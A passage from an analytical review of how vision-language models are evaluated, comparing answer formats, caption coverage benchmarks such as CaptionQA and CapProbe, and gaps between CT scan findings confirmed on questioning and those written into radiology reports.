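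The rule can also be too generous. The correct answer to the logo question is "Angie's", but "Angle's" differs in only one of seven characters, so it scores 0.86 and passes. The true/false question for the same image asks whether the word is "angle's", and the correct answer is "no". A model that misreads the logo this way would pass the short-answer question and fail the supposedly easier true/false one. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues give the threshold as 0.5 instead of 0.4 but report the same scores, so it is unclear which threshold they used.

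Some items don't test the same fact three times. For a photograph of the Dom Tower in Utrecht, the true/false question asks whether it shows the Great Palace Mosaic Museum. The wrong options in the multiple-choice question are the Eiffel Tower, the Leaning Tower of Pisa and Big Ben, which a model could rule out without having seen the Dom Tower. The short-answer question asks for the city. At least one item has contradictory answer keys. According to its true/false key, a group of horses is playing or competing rather than grazing, but the other two keys give grazing as the correct answer.

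Despite these flaws, the scores suggest that a correct answer in a harder format doesn't guarantee one in an easier format. GPT-4o gave the right short answer for 64.4% of the perception items and got all three questions right for 55.0%. So for about 15% of the items where its short answer was correct, it got at least one of the other two questions wrong. For reasoning and knowledge items, the figure is about 40%.

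### What does agreement with the caption measure?

Accuracy and agreement are almost bound to correlate, because an answer and a caption that both state the fact correctly also agree. Suppose one model gets 80% of its answers and 80% of its captions right, another gets 50% of each right, and correctness in one format is independent of correctness in the other. Correct pairs alone would produce 64% agreement for the first model and 25% for the second. The high correlations therefore don't show that a model uses the same information to answer questions and to describe images. Showing that would require checking whether agreement exceeds what the two accuracies predict, and ConBench has no answer key for measuring caption accuracy.

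Zhang and colleagues explain the order of agreement with a short mathematical argument. Suppose a model's caption would mention three laptops with probability 0.60, two with 0.25 and five with 0.15. The multiple-choice question rules out five laptops. If the model drops that possibility and rescales the rest, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.15, the probability it dropped. A short-answer question rules out nothing, so the distance is zero. On this account, the more answers a question allows, the closer the answer stays to the caption.

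The argument works for multiple choice and short answers but is harder to apply to true/false questions. An answer of "no" is compatible with both two laptops and five, so it should agree with more captions than any single number would.

Guessing offers another explanation for the low true/false agreement. A model that can't count the laptops may guess "yes", which happens to be correct, and then write "two laptops" in its caption. Asked for a number, it may well write "2" both times, which is wrong but consistent. GPT-4o's scores fit this. If one weights the three areas by their size, it got about 79% of the true/false questions right, but only 58% of its true/false answers agreed with the caption. For roughly a fifth of the images or more, then, a correct answer had no support in the caption. With short answers it was the other way round, with about 53% correct and 66% in agreement, so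 for at least an eighth of the images the caption agreed with an answer that counted as wrong. These may be repeated mistakes or valid synonyms that the spelling rule rejected. (The totals are approximate, since the reported ConScore[D] doesn't equal the weighted average of its three parts.)

This seems to conflict with another of the paper's findings, that consistent wrong answers are very rare. Wrong multiple-choice answers matched wrong short answers for at most 0.5% of the images. But a model that counts five laptops can't choose "five" if the options stop at four, so the experiment's design partly explains the low figure.

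The verdicts also mix omissions with contradictions. If the caption says "several laptops", GPT-4 must still decide whether "3" is correct according to the caption. A "no" could mean that the caption gives another number or that it gives none. This affects the comparison between proprietary and open models. At the same true/false accuracy, the proprietary models' answers agreed with their captions about 3 points more often than the trend for all models would predict. Longer captions that leave out less could produce this lead even if proprietary models contradict themselves as often as open ones.

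### Asking the model about its own doubts

The researchers also tried to improve captions by making models check them. In a small sample from two models, correct answers had an average probability of 0.90 to 0.99 and wrong ones 0.61 to 0.82, which suggested that low probability could flag mistakes. Their method, Trigger-based Diagnostic Refinement, needs no training:

1. The model writes a caption, and the program records the probability of each word.
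2. The program keeps only nouns, adjectives and words for quantities, and picks those with a probability below 0.85.
3. For each of these words it asks the model a yes/no question, such as "Is there a cat in the picture?"
4. It puts the question and the model's answer into a new prompt and asks for another caption.

ConScore[C] rose from 48.3 to 57.4 for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and from 49.6 to 60.2 for MiniGemini-34B. Most of LLaVA-NeXT's gain came from true/false agreement, which rose from 46.0% to 69.1%. Multiple-choice agreement rose from 52.2% to 57.4%, and short-answer agreement fell from 46.8% to 45.7%. If the new captions were simply more accurate, short-answer agreement would probably have risen too.

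The new caption may instead repeat the yes/no answers in its prompt. The inserted questions are not the benchmark's own, so the model isn't copying its test answers directly. But if it tends to say "yes" to both sets of questions, a caption that repeats those answers will agree better with its true/false answers, whether or not either is right. This seems to have happened in one published example. MiniGemini's first caption of a breakfast tray listed eight items, including one banana. The revised caption opens with "a total of two bananas", adds that they are yellow and ripe, and no longer mentions the bowl of sauce or the sugar packet.

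MiniGemini's results are more encouraging, since its short-answer agreement rose by 6.7 points. Two checks that the experiment did not include could show whether the captions improved or only repeated the inserted answers. One is to insert deliberately wrong answers and see whether the captions follow them, and the other is to score the captions against the image.

### Does the order hold in newer models?

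Newer models still have higher raw accuracy on multiple choice than on free text, but corrections for guessing and scoring remove much of the difference. Yes/no questions are not reliably the easiest format.

The closest repetition of ConBench uses videos. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dr.V*, asked four models about 1,000 facts, each as a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question with four options and a caption task. The table adds the chance-corrected scores:

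| Raw → corrected | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.2 → 76.4 | 79.6 → 72.8 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 → 73.0 | 77.2 → 69.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.1 → 66.2 | 72.9 → 63.9 | 65.9 |
| InternVL2 | 79.5 → 58.9 | 69.4 → 59.2 | 62.5 |

Luo and colleagues see a clear increase in difficulty from yes/no questions to captions. After correction, however, captions score slightly higher than multiple choice for all four models, and higher than every other format for InternVL2.

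In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models, including several newer ones, on ConBench. They split each multiple-choice question into one yes/no question per option. To pass, a model had to confirm the right option and reject all the others. They measured this by combining the probability of "yes" for the right option with that of "no" for the most tempting wrong one. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best multiple-choice accuracy, 76.5%, but passed this stricter test on only 21.4% of the items. Gemma 3 12B did better, with 46.2%. Most of the single answers could still be right despite these low figures, since four independent answers that are each right 68% of the time would all be right in about 21% of cases. The results also show that seeing the options side by side helps. A model that finds two of them plausible can pick the better one, whereas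 in separate questions it may say "yes" to both. The researchers leave extending the test to free text as an open problem, so their results don't update the caption scores.

Models can also fail a closed-form question after answering an open one correctly. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly without options and had GPT-5.1 rewrite them as yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each got more than 15% of the rewritten questions wrong on GQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs. This is close to the 15% implied by GPT-4o's perception scores on ConBench. The design leaves out questions that a model answers wrongly without options and correctly with them, so it can't show which format is easier overall.

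Fan and colleagues suggest that models attend less to the relevant part of an image when a question is closed-form. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that part received 19% of visual attention for open questions and 12 to 13% for the two closed-form formats. Artificially raising this share improved accuracy by 1 to 3 points, which supports the idea but explains only a small part of the failures.

The best evidence for a recent proprietary model comes from *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026), which tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks with and without the answer options. Accuracy was higher with the options on all six, but the size of the gap depended heavily on how the free-text answers were scored. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, the model scored 80.6% with options. When it answered without them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted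 22.6% of its answers as correct and GPT-5.4 mini accepted 30.2%. When another language model matched the same answers to the closest option, accuracy was 73.9%, which reduced the gap from 50–58 points to 7. The matching may be too lenient, since a vague answer can still be closest to the right option, but the judges may also have rejected answers for omitting details that the question didn't require.

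An option can also give the answer away. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, open models had to count the blocks in a 3D object. Giving them five options to choose from raised their accuracy by 39 points on average. In this control experiment, the right number was always the middle option, and Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images by always choosing it.

Piercy and colleagues also tested whether answer options help models find evidence or only help them choose an answer. They used three AI agents that search a video in several steps. The agents saw the options either from the start or only after they had finished searching. Across the six benchmarks, accuracy in the two conditions never differed by more than 3.4 points. The agents had usually found enough evidence to pick the right option before they saw the options, even when a judge would have rejected the answer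 they wrote in their own words.

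## Answering from the image and answering from the model's caption

The agents that Piercy and colleagues tested knew the question while they searched the video, but someone writing a caption usually doesn't know what readers will want to find out. In caption-only answering, a vision-language model likewise describes an image without seeing any questions, and a reader model then answers questions from the description alone. The vision-language model also answers the same questions while viewing the image. If it does better than the reader, its description may have left out or misstated things that it can report when asked.

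This avoids two limits of the earlier tests. THRONE checks descriptions for only 80 kinds of object, and ConBench's caption requests often reveal which fact matters.

### How CaptionQA works

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, used 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image. The images cover four domains: everyday photographs, documents such as tax forms and financial reports, product pages from online shops, and robotics scenes, where a machine might need to know which way a handle points. They built the questions in five steps:

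1. Experts edited drafts by GPT-5 into a list of 69 kinds of information that someone might need from such images, for example an object's material or a table's headers.
2. GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini wrote questions about each image for each kind of information.
3. Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, tried each question ten times without the image. If it did noticeably better than chance, the researchers dropped the question.
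4. A program grouped near-duplicates and kept one question from each group.
5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the remaining questions with the image. Questions on which both chose the original answer went straight into the test, and people reviewed the rest.

In the standard version of the test, a model writes a caption in response to the prompt "Describe this image in detail." Qwen2.5-72B, now acting as the reader, answers the questions from that caption. It can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption," except on yes/no questions.

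The paper reports two measures that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of questions the reader gets right, so declining to answer counts as a failure. The score gives partial credit for declining. With K regular options, a question earns

- 1 point for a right answer,
- 0 points for a wrong answer,
- 1/K + 0.05 points for "cannot answer".

With four options, declining to answer earns 0.30 points, slightly more than the 0.25 that a random guess earns on average. If the reader gets 60 of 100 such questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its accuracy is 60% but the caption's score is 69. If it answered those 30 questions wrongly instead, its accuracy would still be 60%, but the caption's score would be 60. The rule therefore penalises a caption less for omitting information than for misleading the reader.

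The partial credit also gives nearly useless captions a respectable score. When given Mistral Small's captions of photographs, the reader declined 96.5% of the questions it could decline. The captions still scored 36, although the reader's accuracy was only 15%, about what it would get by flipping a coin on the yes/no questions. Accuracy is a better measure for comparing captions with answers from the image, so all the gaps below are differences in accuracy.

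### How much the captions lose

Yang and colleagues tested seven models in both conditions. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gaps in percentage points. The image column is the sum of the caption accuracy and the gap, averaged over the four domains.

| Model | From image | From caption | Gap | Products | Documents | Photographs | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.9 | 88.7 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
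| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.7 | 87.0 | 10.7 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 95.7 | 84.7 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 94.8 | 80.7 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 17.1 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0 | 73.6 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 95.3 | 74.6 | 20.7 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 88.9 | 56.4 | 32.4 | 25.0 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 41.8 |

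A model's accuracy when answering from the image is a poor guide to how much its captions contain. All seven models answer at least 88% of the questions correctly from the image, but their captions differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B are 1.1 points apart when they answer from the image, but 17.2 points apart when the reader works from their captions. (The paper's introduction suggests a difference of up to 32% for this pair, but that figure matches the difference between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision.) InternVL3.5 beats Claude by 5 points from images but by only 1 from captions.

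Lucky guesses explain little of this. If every question had four options, correcting for chance would lower LLaVA-OneVision's image-based accuracy from 88.9% to 85.2% and GPT-5's from 97.9% to 97.2%.

The gap is smallest for product pages in most models and largest for robotics scenes in all of them. A product page has an obvious subject, and its text often states the facts a shopper needs. A robotics scene may contain dozens of objects, and the questions are about their shape, material, orientation and position. Across the study's 24 captioning models, the reader declined to answer an average of 37% of the questions about such details.

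Declined questions also account for most of the difference between models. On the robotics scenes, the reader declined 9% of the questions it could decline when using GPT-5's captions, 36% with Claude's and 44% with LLaVA-OneVision's. For each of the three, it answered only about 7 to 12% of all questions wrongly. The weaker captions seldom led the reader to a false answer, so most of the gap seems to come from information they left out.

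Yes/no questions, which make up 30% of the questions about photographs, are harder to interpret. If a caption doesn't mention a cat, the reader still has to answer "yes" or "no" to "Is there a cat in the image?" and may answer "no" because of the omission. The caption then gets credit for a fact it never stated if there is no cat, while the omission looks like an error if there is one.

### What the request changes

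Yang and colleagues also varied the request. When they asked for "a very short caption", the models wrote 21 words on average. "Describe this image in detail" produced 317 words and raised accuracy by 33.8 points, averaged over 25 categories of question. A request for a very long and detailed caption produced 471 words and added only 0.35 points. (The supplement gives slightly different lengths: 22, 356 and 510 words.)

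The 33.8-point average understates the effect on a capable model because it includes Mistral Small and InternVL3-78B, whose captions were nearly useless under every request. This was probably due to a technical fault, since the smaller InternVL3 models did far better. GPT-5's accuracy rose 51 points, from 38% with the very short caption to 89% with the detailed one. That rise is more than five times the gap that remains between GPT-5's detailed captions and its answers from the image. Someone who saw only the short captions might conclude that GPT-5 recognises very little.

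The results for the longest captions also varied around the average of 0.35 points. LLaVA-OneVision gained 3.8 points and Claude 2.9, while GPT-5 lost 0.2. Some models apparently end their captions earlier than necessary when asked only for "detail".

Accuracy fell when the researchers told the model which topics to cover. Their request listed headings from their own scheme, such as colour or object presence, with an instruction to skip any that didn't apply. It produced the longest captions of all, at 650 words by the supplement's count, but accuracy was 10.8 points lower on average than with the request for a very long caption, and lower in 23 of the 25 categories. GPT-5's accuracy on documents was 90% after the plain request for detail and 65% after the list.

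Yang and colleagues attribute this to models imitating the list's format. In their example, GPT-5 writes a few words under each heading, where its ordinary captions would describe the scene. They also suggest that the list pushes models to invent details, but their figures point more towards omission, because the share of questions the reader was willing to answer fell by 8.8 points, nearly as much as accuracy. Claude's captions, however, led to more right answers with the list than with the plain request in all four domains, with an average gain of 2.2 points. This particular list worked badly for most models, but that doesn't establish a general rule against telling models what to cover.

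### Under-described or missing?

Yang and colleagues use the gains from longer captions to separate two causes. For document structure and text on product pages, accuracy was 41 to 56 points higher with detailed captions than with very short ones. They call this a verbalization bottleneck, meaning that the model has the information but doesn't describe it fully. The robotics categories gained only 6 to 34 points. They attribute this to an information bottleneck, in which longer captions still lack the required details because the task needs "richer visual understanding" than current models have.

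The distinction is useful, but the size of the gain can't establish it, because a category may gain little when even the short captions already cover it. This seems to be the case for questions about the activity in a robotics scene, which had some of the smallest gains of any category. A short caption such as "a person washing dishes" answers many of them. With detailed captions, this category had the highest average score of the six in robotics.

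The answers from the image are also evidence that captions don't usually omit details because the model can't recognize them. GPT-5 got 98% of the robotics questions right when it saw the image, and LLaVA-OneVision got 90%, but answers based on their captions were right only 84% and 48% of the time. However, the questions also help the model find the details. A model asked whether a handle is on the left or the right may answer correctly even if it never registered the handle while describing the room. The comparison therefore shows that the model can extract the fact when asked, but not that it had already registered the fact and left it out of the caption.

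### What else is in the gap

GPT-5 answers the questions from the image, but Qwen2.5-72B answers them from the caption, so the two conditions differ in the reader as well as the source of information. If Qwen misreads a clear sentence, or declines to answer when a modest inference would be enough, the gap grows even though the caption contains the fact. In a trial on a fixed set of captions, Qwen2.5-72B was right 69% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5 as a reader. It also sometimes answered without the necessary information, failing to choose "cannot answer" in about 7% of cases when given no caption. Having each model answer from its own caption would remove the difference between readers, but a model might then guess what it had meant by its own vague phrases.

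GPT-5 wrote some of the test questions, and a question entered the test most easily when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave the intended answer. This reduced human review by more than 90%, but it also means these two models had already answered most of the questions correctly from the image, so their scores of nearly 98% are partly a result of the selection. Their higher image scores widen the gap between answering from the image and answering from the caption. But GPT-5 may also tend to describe the sort of thing it asks about, which would narrow its gap, so the net effect is unclear. The comparison between Claude and LLaVA-OneVision is safer because neither model helped write or select the questions.

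The captions also have to cover many questions. A caption of 317 words has about six words for each of the 50 questions, and some of the questions are about details that hardly anyone would mention, such as whether the umbrella-like canopy above a scooter is open or closed. The reader got that question wrong or declined to answer it for every model's caption. A person who left this detail out of a description of the street would not have made a mistake. All the captions in the comparison came from models, so it is unclear how many of the questions could be answered from a careful human description, and how much of GPT-5's 9-point gap is a shortfall.

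CaptionQA measures how completely a caption can replace an image across many possible uses. An omission is good evidence that a model failed to use what it can recognise when the caption leaves out the total on an invoice, but not when it leaves out the state of the canopy.

### Coverage and length in models from 2026

*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) asked even more questions per image, 74 on average, and tied each one to a particular part of the image. Segmentation software divided 346 images into 1,868 regions, including background such as sky and walls. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded the details of every region, and then Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrote questions about them. Three annotators checked all the questions, leaving 25,650. The models under test were given the prompt "Please describe this image in detail", and Qwen3-32B answered the questions from their captions, again with the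 option to decline.

In this test, coverage is the share of questions the reader answers, rightly or wrongly. It is a proxy for the share of facts the caption mentions. Overall accuracy is coverage multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. Density is roughly the overall accuracy, as a fraction, per thousand tokens of caption.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy when answered | Overall accuracy | Tokens per caption | Density |
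|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 93.3% | 68.7% | 561 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 67.7% | 93.2% | 63.1% | 433 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 93.4% | 54.4% | 349 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 93.9% | 47.5% | 222 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 94.5% | 34.4% | 173 | 1.91 |

When the reader answers, it is right about 93% of the time for all 13 models in the study. The models differ almost entirely in how many questions the reader can answer from their captions, as on CaptionQA's robotics scenes. The reader found no answer to half of the questions in GPT-5.5's captions, although GPT-5.5 had helped write the questions.

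GPT-5.5 has the highest density in this table, about 21 points of accuracy per 100 tokens, because its captions are much shorter than Gemini's. Gemini's captions average 339 more tokens and score 21 points higher, a gain of about 6 points per additional 100 tokens. Some decline is expected, since captions tend to begin with the things that answer the most questions. A single sentence naming the scene might have a higher density than any of these captions and still be of little use. Density is useful to someone who pays by the token, but it is a poor measure of whether the model mentioned enough.

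Caption length alone doesn't determine coverage. Qwen3.5-27B used 529 tokens per caption and the larger Qwen3.5-397B only 409, yet the larger model's coverage was slightly higher (66.3% against 65.1%). Huang and colleagues did not have the models answer the questions from the image, so their results measure coverage but not the format gap. GPT-5.5's short captions could therefore reflect a tendency toward brevity, weaker recognition or both.

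Huang and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the reader. Given the same captions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-8B reached 43.3% overall accuracy, Qwen3-32B 68.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 78.2%. This 35-point spread is as large as the difference between Gemini's and GPT-4o's captions with a fixed reader. They attribute most of it to how readily each reader declines to answer. The three best captioning models ranked in the same order with all three readers, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute figures. For CaptionQA, this suggests that the order of the models is more reliable than the exact size of GPT-5's gap.

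### Mentioned, and mentioned correctly

A checklist can show whether a caption mentions a fact without anyone having to answer a question from it. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, had people write long captions for 300 images and break them down into 14,965 checklist items, about 50 per image. Qwen2.5-72B compares each model's caption with the list and marks every item as correctly described, incorrectly described or not mentioned. Two measures follow:

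coverage = (correct + incorrect) / all items

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Coverage here includes facts that the caption gets wrong. If the kitchen checklist contains a red cup and the caption describes a blue one, the cup counts towards coverage but lowers precision. Coverage multiplied by precision is roughly the caption's recall, which is in the last column of the table.

| Model | Coverage | Precision | Stated correctly (approx.) |
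|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2% | 82.5% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 79.0% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.5% | 86.1% | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5% | 72.6% | 34% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 48.3% | 65.2% | 31% |

GPT-5.5 mentions more of the items than Qwen3-VL-32B but gets more of them wrong, so the two state nearly the same number of correct facts. The smallest InternVL3.5 model also mentions slightly more than the 8B version and is less often right. These differences matter when captions are used as training data. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, coverage (how much a caption mentions) better predicted the performance of models that interpret images, while precision (how much of what it mentions is correct) better predicted the performance of models that generate them.

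This precision is narrower than the one defined earlier because it counts only items on the checklist. If a caption mentions a vase that isn't in the image and the checklist has no item about a vase, the error doesn't lower the score, so a model could fill its captions with such objects and still have perfect precision.

The wording of the items may cause errors in the other direction. Many items ask whether the caption mentions something, for example "Are large tubular slides mentioned in the description?" If the caption doesn't mention the slides, the judge should choose "not mentioned", but the natural reply is "no", which is the label for an incorrect description. When the judge answers "no", the omission is counted as a mistake, which raises coverage and lowers precision. This could be one reason why Gemini's precision is 82.5% here, while the reader in CapProbe was right 93% of the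 time when it answered from Gemini's captions.

The coverage gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also differs between the two tests. GPT-5.5 trails by 23 points in CapProbe and 7 in CAPEval. Coverage scores depend on which details a test checks. CAPEval's list comes from what people chose to write down, while CapProbe has about 14 questions for every region, however minor. GPT-5.5 may mostly leave out details that people would also consider minor. Gemini may also have an advantage in CapProbe because it supplied the descriptions used to create the questions.

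### Turning the caption back into a picture

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, tested captions by turning them back into images instead of giving them to a text reader. A model describes the original image in at most 200 words, and Qwen-Image, an image generator, draws a new one from the description. A vision-language model, the judge, then answers standard benchmark questions twice, once from the original image and once from the new one. Because the same judge answers both times, the gap can't come from a difference in answering ability, as it can in CaptionQA. But the model that wrote the caption never answers a question, so the result measures what the caption and the generator preserve, not what the captioner could have said if asked.

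For each type of task, the table compares the judge's result on the original images with its result on pictures made from the best model's captions. The first three rows are accuracies. For locating objects, the judge draws a box, and the measure is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

| Task | Original image | Best captions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
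| General questions | 65.8 | 61.0 | 4.7 |
| Maths and diagrams | 33.4 | 30.1 | 3.3 |
| Reading text | 61.4 | 41.5 | 20.0 |
| Locating objects | 36.5 | 23.7 | 12.8 |

(The paper's text gives 13.3 for locating objects, but its table implies 12.8.)

The small gap for maths and diagrams is less impressive than it looks, because the judge gets only a third of those questions right even with the original image. We can roughly allow for this by treating the judge's accuracy with captions from ShowAndTell, a simple captioning system from 2015, as a floor. Of the difference in accuracy between that floor and the original image, the best captions lose about 74% on locating objects, the largest loss, compared with 39% on reading text, 19% on maths and diagrams, and 13% on general questions.

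Tang and colleagues point out that the generator contributes to these losses. It may garble lettering that the caption quoted correctly, or put an object on the left when the caption didn't specify a side. Switching to a second generator changed the scores on their own, smaller question set by only 1 to 3 points. That set mixes 15 kinds of question, though, so the overall figure could hide a larger effect on questions about text.

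CaptionQA suggests that the loss of text is not mainly inherent in captions. Answers based on GPT-5's captions came within 7 points of its accuracy with the image on documents and within 5 on product pages, both of which contain a lot of text. The 200-word limit and the generator's trouble with lettering probably account for a good part of the 20-point gap. When a model reads the caption as text, any price quoted in it is preserved exactly.

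With Qwen3-VL-32B's captions, scores on the smaller question set were 62.3 at a caption limit of 100 words, 56.7 at 200, 62.8 at 300 and 62.8 at 400. The dip at 200 probably comes from something in the set-up other than the length limit, because it also appears for BLIP, an older model whose captions are short at any limit. Apart from the dip, extra length hardly helps, but this may be because the generator is unable to use a long description.

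The evidence from the two methods agrees better on position. In CaptionQA, which involved no generator, spatial questions had the lowest average score of the six categories for photographs. The reader declined to answer 31% of them, against 15% of the questions about the scene as a whole. A caption that places the cup "on the table" can satisfy most people but is not precise enough to tell a robot where to reach.

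## Medical scans: findings confirmed on request and missing from the report

A radiology report has a clearer purpose than a description of a street, where people can disagree about whether to mention an open canopy. The report tells the treating doctor what is abnormal in a scan. If a model confirms a lung nodule when asked about it but leaves it out of its report, a doctor who reads only the report won't learn about the nodule.

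In *Decompose and Describe*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked for findings that a model confirms when asked but leaves out of its report. They used computed tomography (CT) scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. They call the difference between a model's score on questions and its score on reports the diagnosis-to-report gap.

### Turning a report into yes/no answers

Wang and colleagues used two collections of scans with radiologists' reports. CT-RATE contains 25,692 chest scans with labels for 18 findings, such as lung nodules, fluid around the lungs and calcified arteries. Merlin contains 25,494 abdominal scans, for which they checked 30 findings. They tested five medical models on CT-RATE: CT-CHAT, MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B, HuluMed-7B and RadSight-8B. HuluMed and RadSight also answered questions and wrote reports about the Merlin scans.

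For each scan, a model answered a separate yes/no question about every finding. It was also asked to "Generate a comprehensive radiology report for this CT scan", a prompt that names no finding. A text classifier (RadBERT for CT-RATE) then used the report to mark each finding as present or not. Both formats therefore produced 18 yes/no labels per chest scan, which the researchers compared with the same reference labels. Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual findings, which gives rare findings as much weight as common ones.

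The table shows F1, precision and recall on CT-RATE, in percent:

| Model | Questions | Reports | Gap in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuluMed-7B | 46.3 / 33.4 / 87.2 | 21.3 / 52.5 / 15.4 | 25.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 24.6 / 27.5 / 59.3 | 7.1 / 28.6 / 5.4 | 17.5 |
| RadSight-8B | 49.7 / 45.1 / 66.8 | 34.6 / 43.9 / 30.9 | 15.1 |
| CT-CHAT | 31.4 / 22.7 / 85.0 | 17.8 / 37.4 / 18.1 | 13.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 20.6 / 33.7 / 27.9 | 13.7 / 39.4 / 12.4 | 6.9 |

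All five models scored higher when answering questions than when writing reports. On Merlin, HuluMed's F1 fell from 17.3 on questions to 3.8 in reports, and its recall fell from 78.1% to 4.0%. RadSight's F1 fell from 40.4 to 19.8.

### How much of the recall is just "yes"?

HuluMed's recall suggests that it recognises 87% of the findings and reports only 15%. But its precision on questions was 33%, so about two thirds of its "yes" answers were wrong according to the labels. On Merlin its precision was 11%, so very roughly nine in ten "yes" answers were wrong.

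Wang and colleagues also give scores that pool all 18 findings, and these can be converted into counts. For every 100 findings in the CT-RATE labels, the models produced the following numbers of correct findings and false alarms:

| Model | Questions | Reports | Reports after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuluMed-7B | 89 correct, 184 false | 18 correct, 13 false | 41 correct, 29 false |
| Lingshu-7B | 55 correct, 209 false | 7 correct, 10 false | 22 correct, 18 false |
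| RadSight-8B | 63 correct, 79 false | 36 correct, 37 false | 39 correct, 38 false |
| CT-CHAT | 82 correct, 333 false | 25 correct, 40 false | 21 correct, 26 false |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 30 correct, 66 false | 10 correct, 19 false | 31 correct, 29 false |

A model that answers "yes" to every question would get a macro-F1 of 31.0 on CT-RATE. CT-CHAT barely exceeds that, and Lingshu and MedGemma fall short of it. The question scores alone are therefore weak evidence that these three models can recognize findings that their reports omit.

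To check how much the models relied on the scans, Wang and colleagues asked the same questions but swapped each scan for another patient's. HuluMed's recall fell from 87.2% to 52.5%, so it still confirmed about half of the findings when given the wrong scan. RadSight's recall fell from 66.8% to 27.3%. CT-CHAT's fell only from 85.0% to 80.0%, so its high recall comes almost entirely from a bias toward confirming findings.

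CT-CHAT's reports separate present from absent findings better than its answers do. *SelfCue* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 3.4 of the 18 findings per CT-RATE scan. From that average, one can estimate that CT-CHAT answers "yes" for 82% of present findings and about 78% of absent ones. Its reports mention 25% of the present findings and about 10% of the absent ones. LLaVA-v1.3's descriptions also showed more ability than its yes/no answers.

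Despite this bias, CT-CHAT's answers contain some information about the findings. Given a random scan with a finding and a random scan without it, the model assigns "yes" a higher probability for the first scan about 70% of the time. With swapped scans this falls to 51%, which is close to chance. But the model says "yes" even when its evidence for a finding is weak.

The gap is harder to dismiss for HuluMed and RadSight because both score well above the always-"yes" baseline. Seeing the right scan raises their recall on questions by 35 and 40 points, respectively. For HuluMed, that gain alone is larger than its total recall in reports, which is 15%.

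*HalluCXR*, the chest X-ray benchmark, shows how a bias towards "yes" can produce a misleading gap between reports and answers. It counts a reply as wrong if it adds a finding or leaves one out. LLaVA-NeXT made errors in 81.7% of its open-ended reports and 20.9% of its yes/no answers. But "no" was the correct answer to only 21% of the questions, and the model answered "yes" by default. When present and absent findings count equally, its accuracy was 50.0%, the level expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Flash had a similar error rate on the questions and an accuracy of 52.7%, while GPT-5.1 reached 74.2%. The paper recommends yes/no questions as a first defence against hallucination, but for LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash the apparent benefit comes mostly from using questions whose correct answer is usually "yes".

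### A comparison with the same number of positive findings

A fairer comparison would have both formats report the same number of findings. Lee, Janizek and Hong (2026) did something close to this within one model in *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose vision-language model, to write reports on CT-RATE scans, and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the 18 findings from the model's visual tokens.

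The reports had a macro-F1 of 39.3. The probe reached 60.3 when the researchers chose the best threshold for each finding, and 47.6 when they made it mark each finding in as many scans as the reports did. So about 8 points of the 21-point gap remain under that restriction, and the other 13 come from letting the probe mark more findings.

This is evidence that the gap is more than a difference in caution. However, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled scans to pick out which patterns in the tokens matter, so its output isn't the model's own answer to a question. The report generator may never have learned to use those patterns.

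In one scan, the probe detected calcified arteries, a stent and lung nodules, but the report described a normal examination. It explicitly denied the nodules, stating that "no nodular or infiltrative lesion is detected in the lung parenchyma". Lee and colleagues chose this scan from 11 that met strict criteria, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. RadBERT treats a denied finding the same as an unmentioned one, so the scores in both studies can't separate contradictions from omissions.

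### What silence means in a medical report

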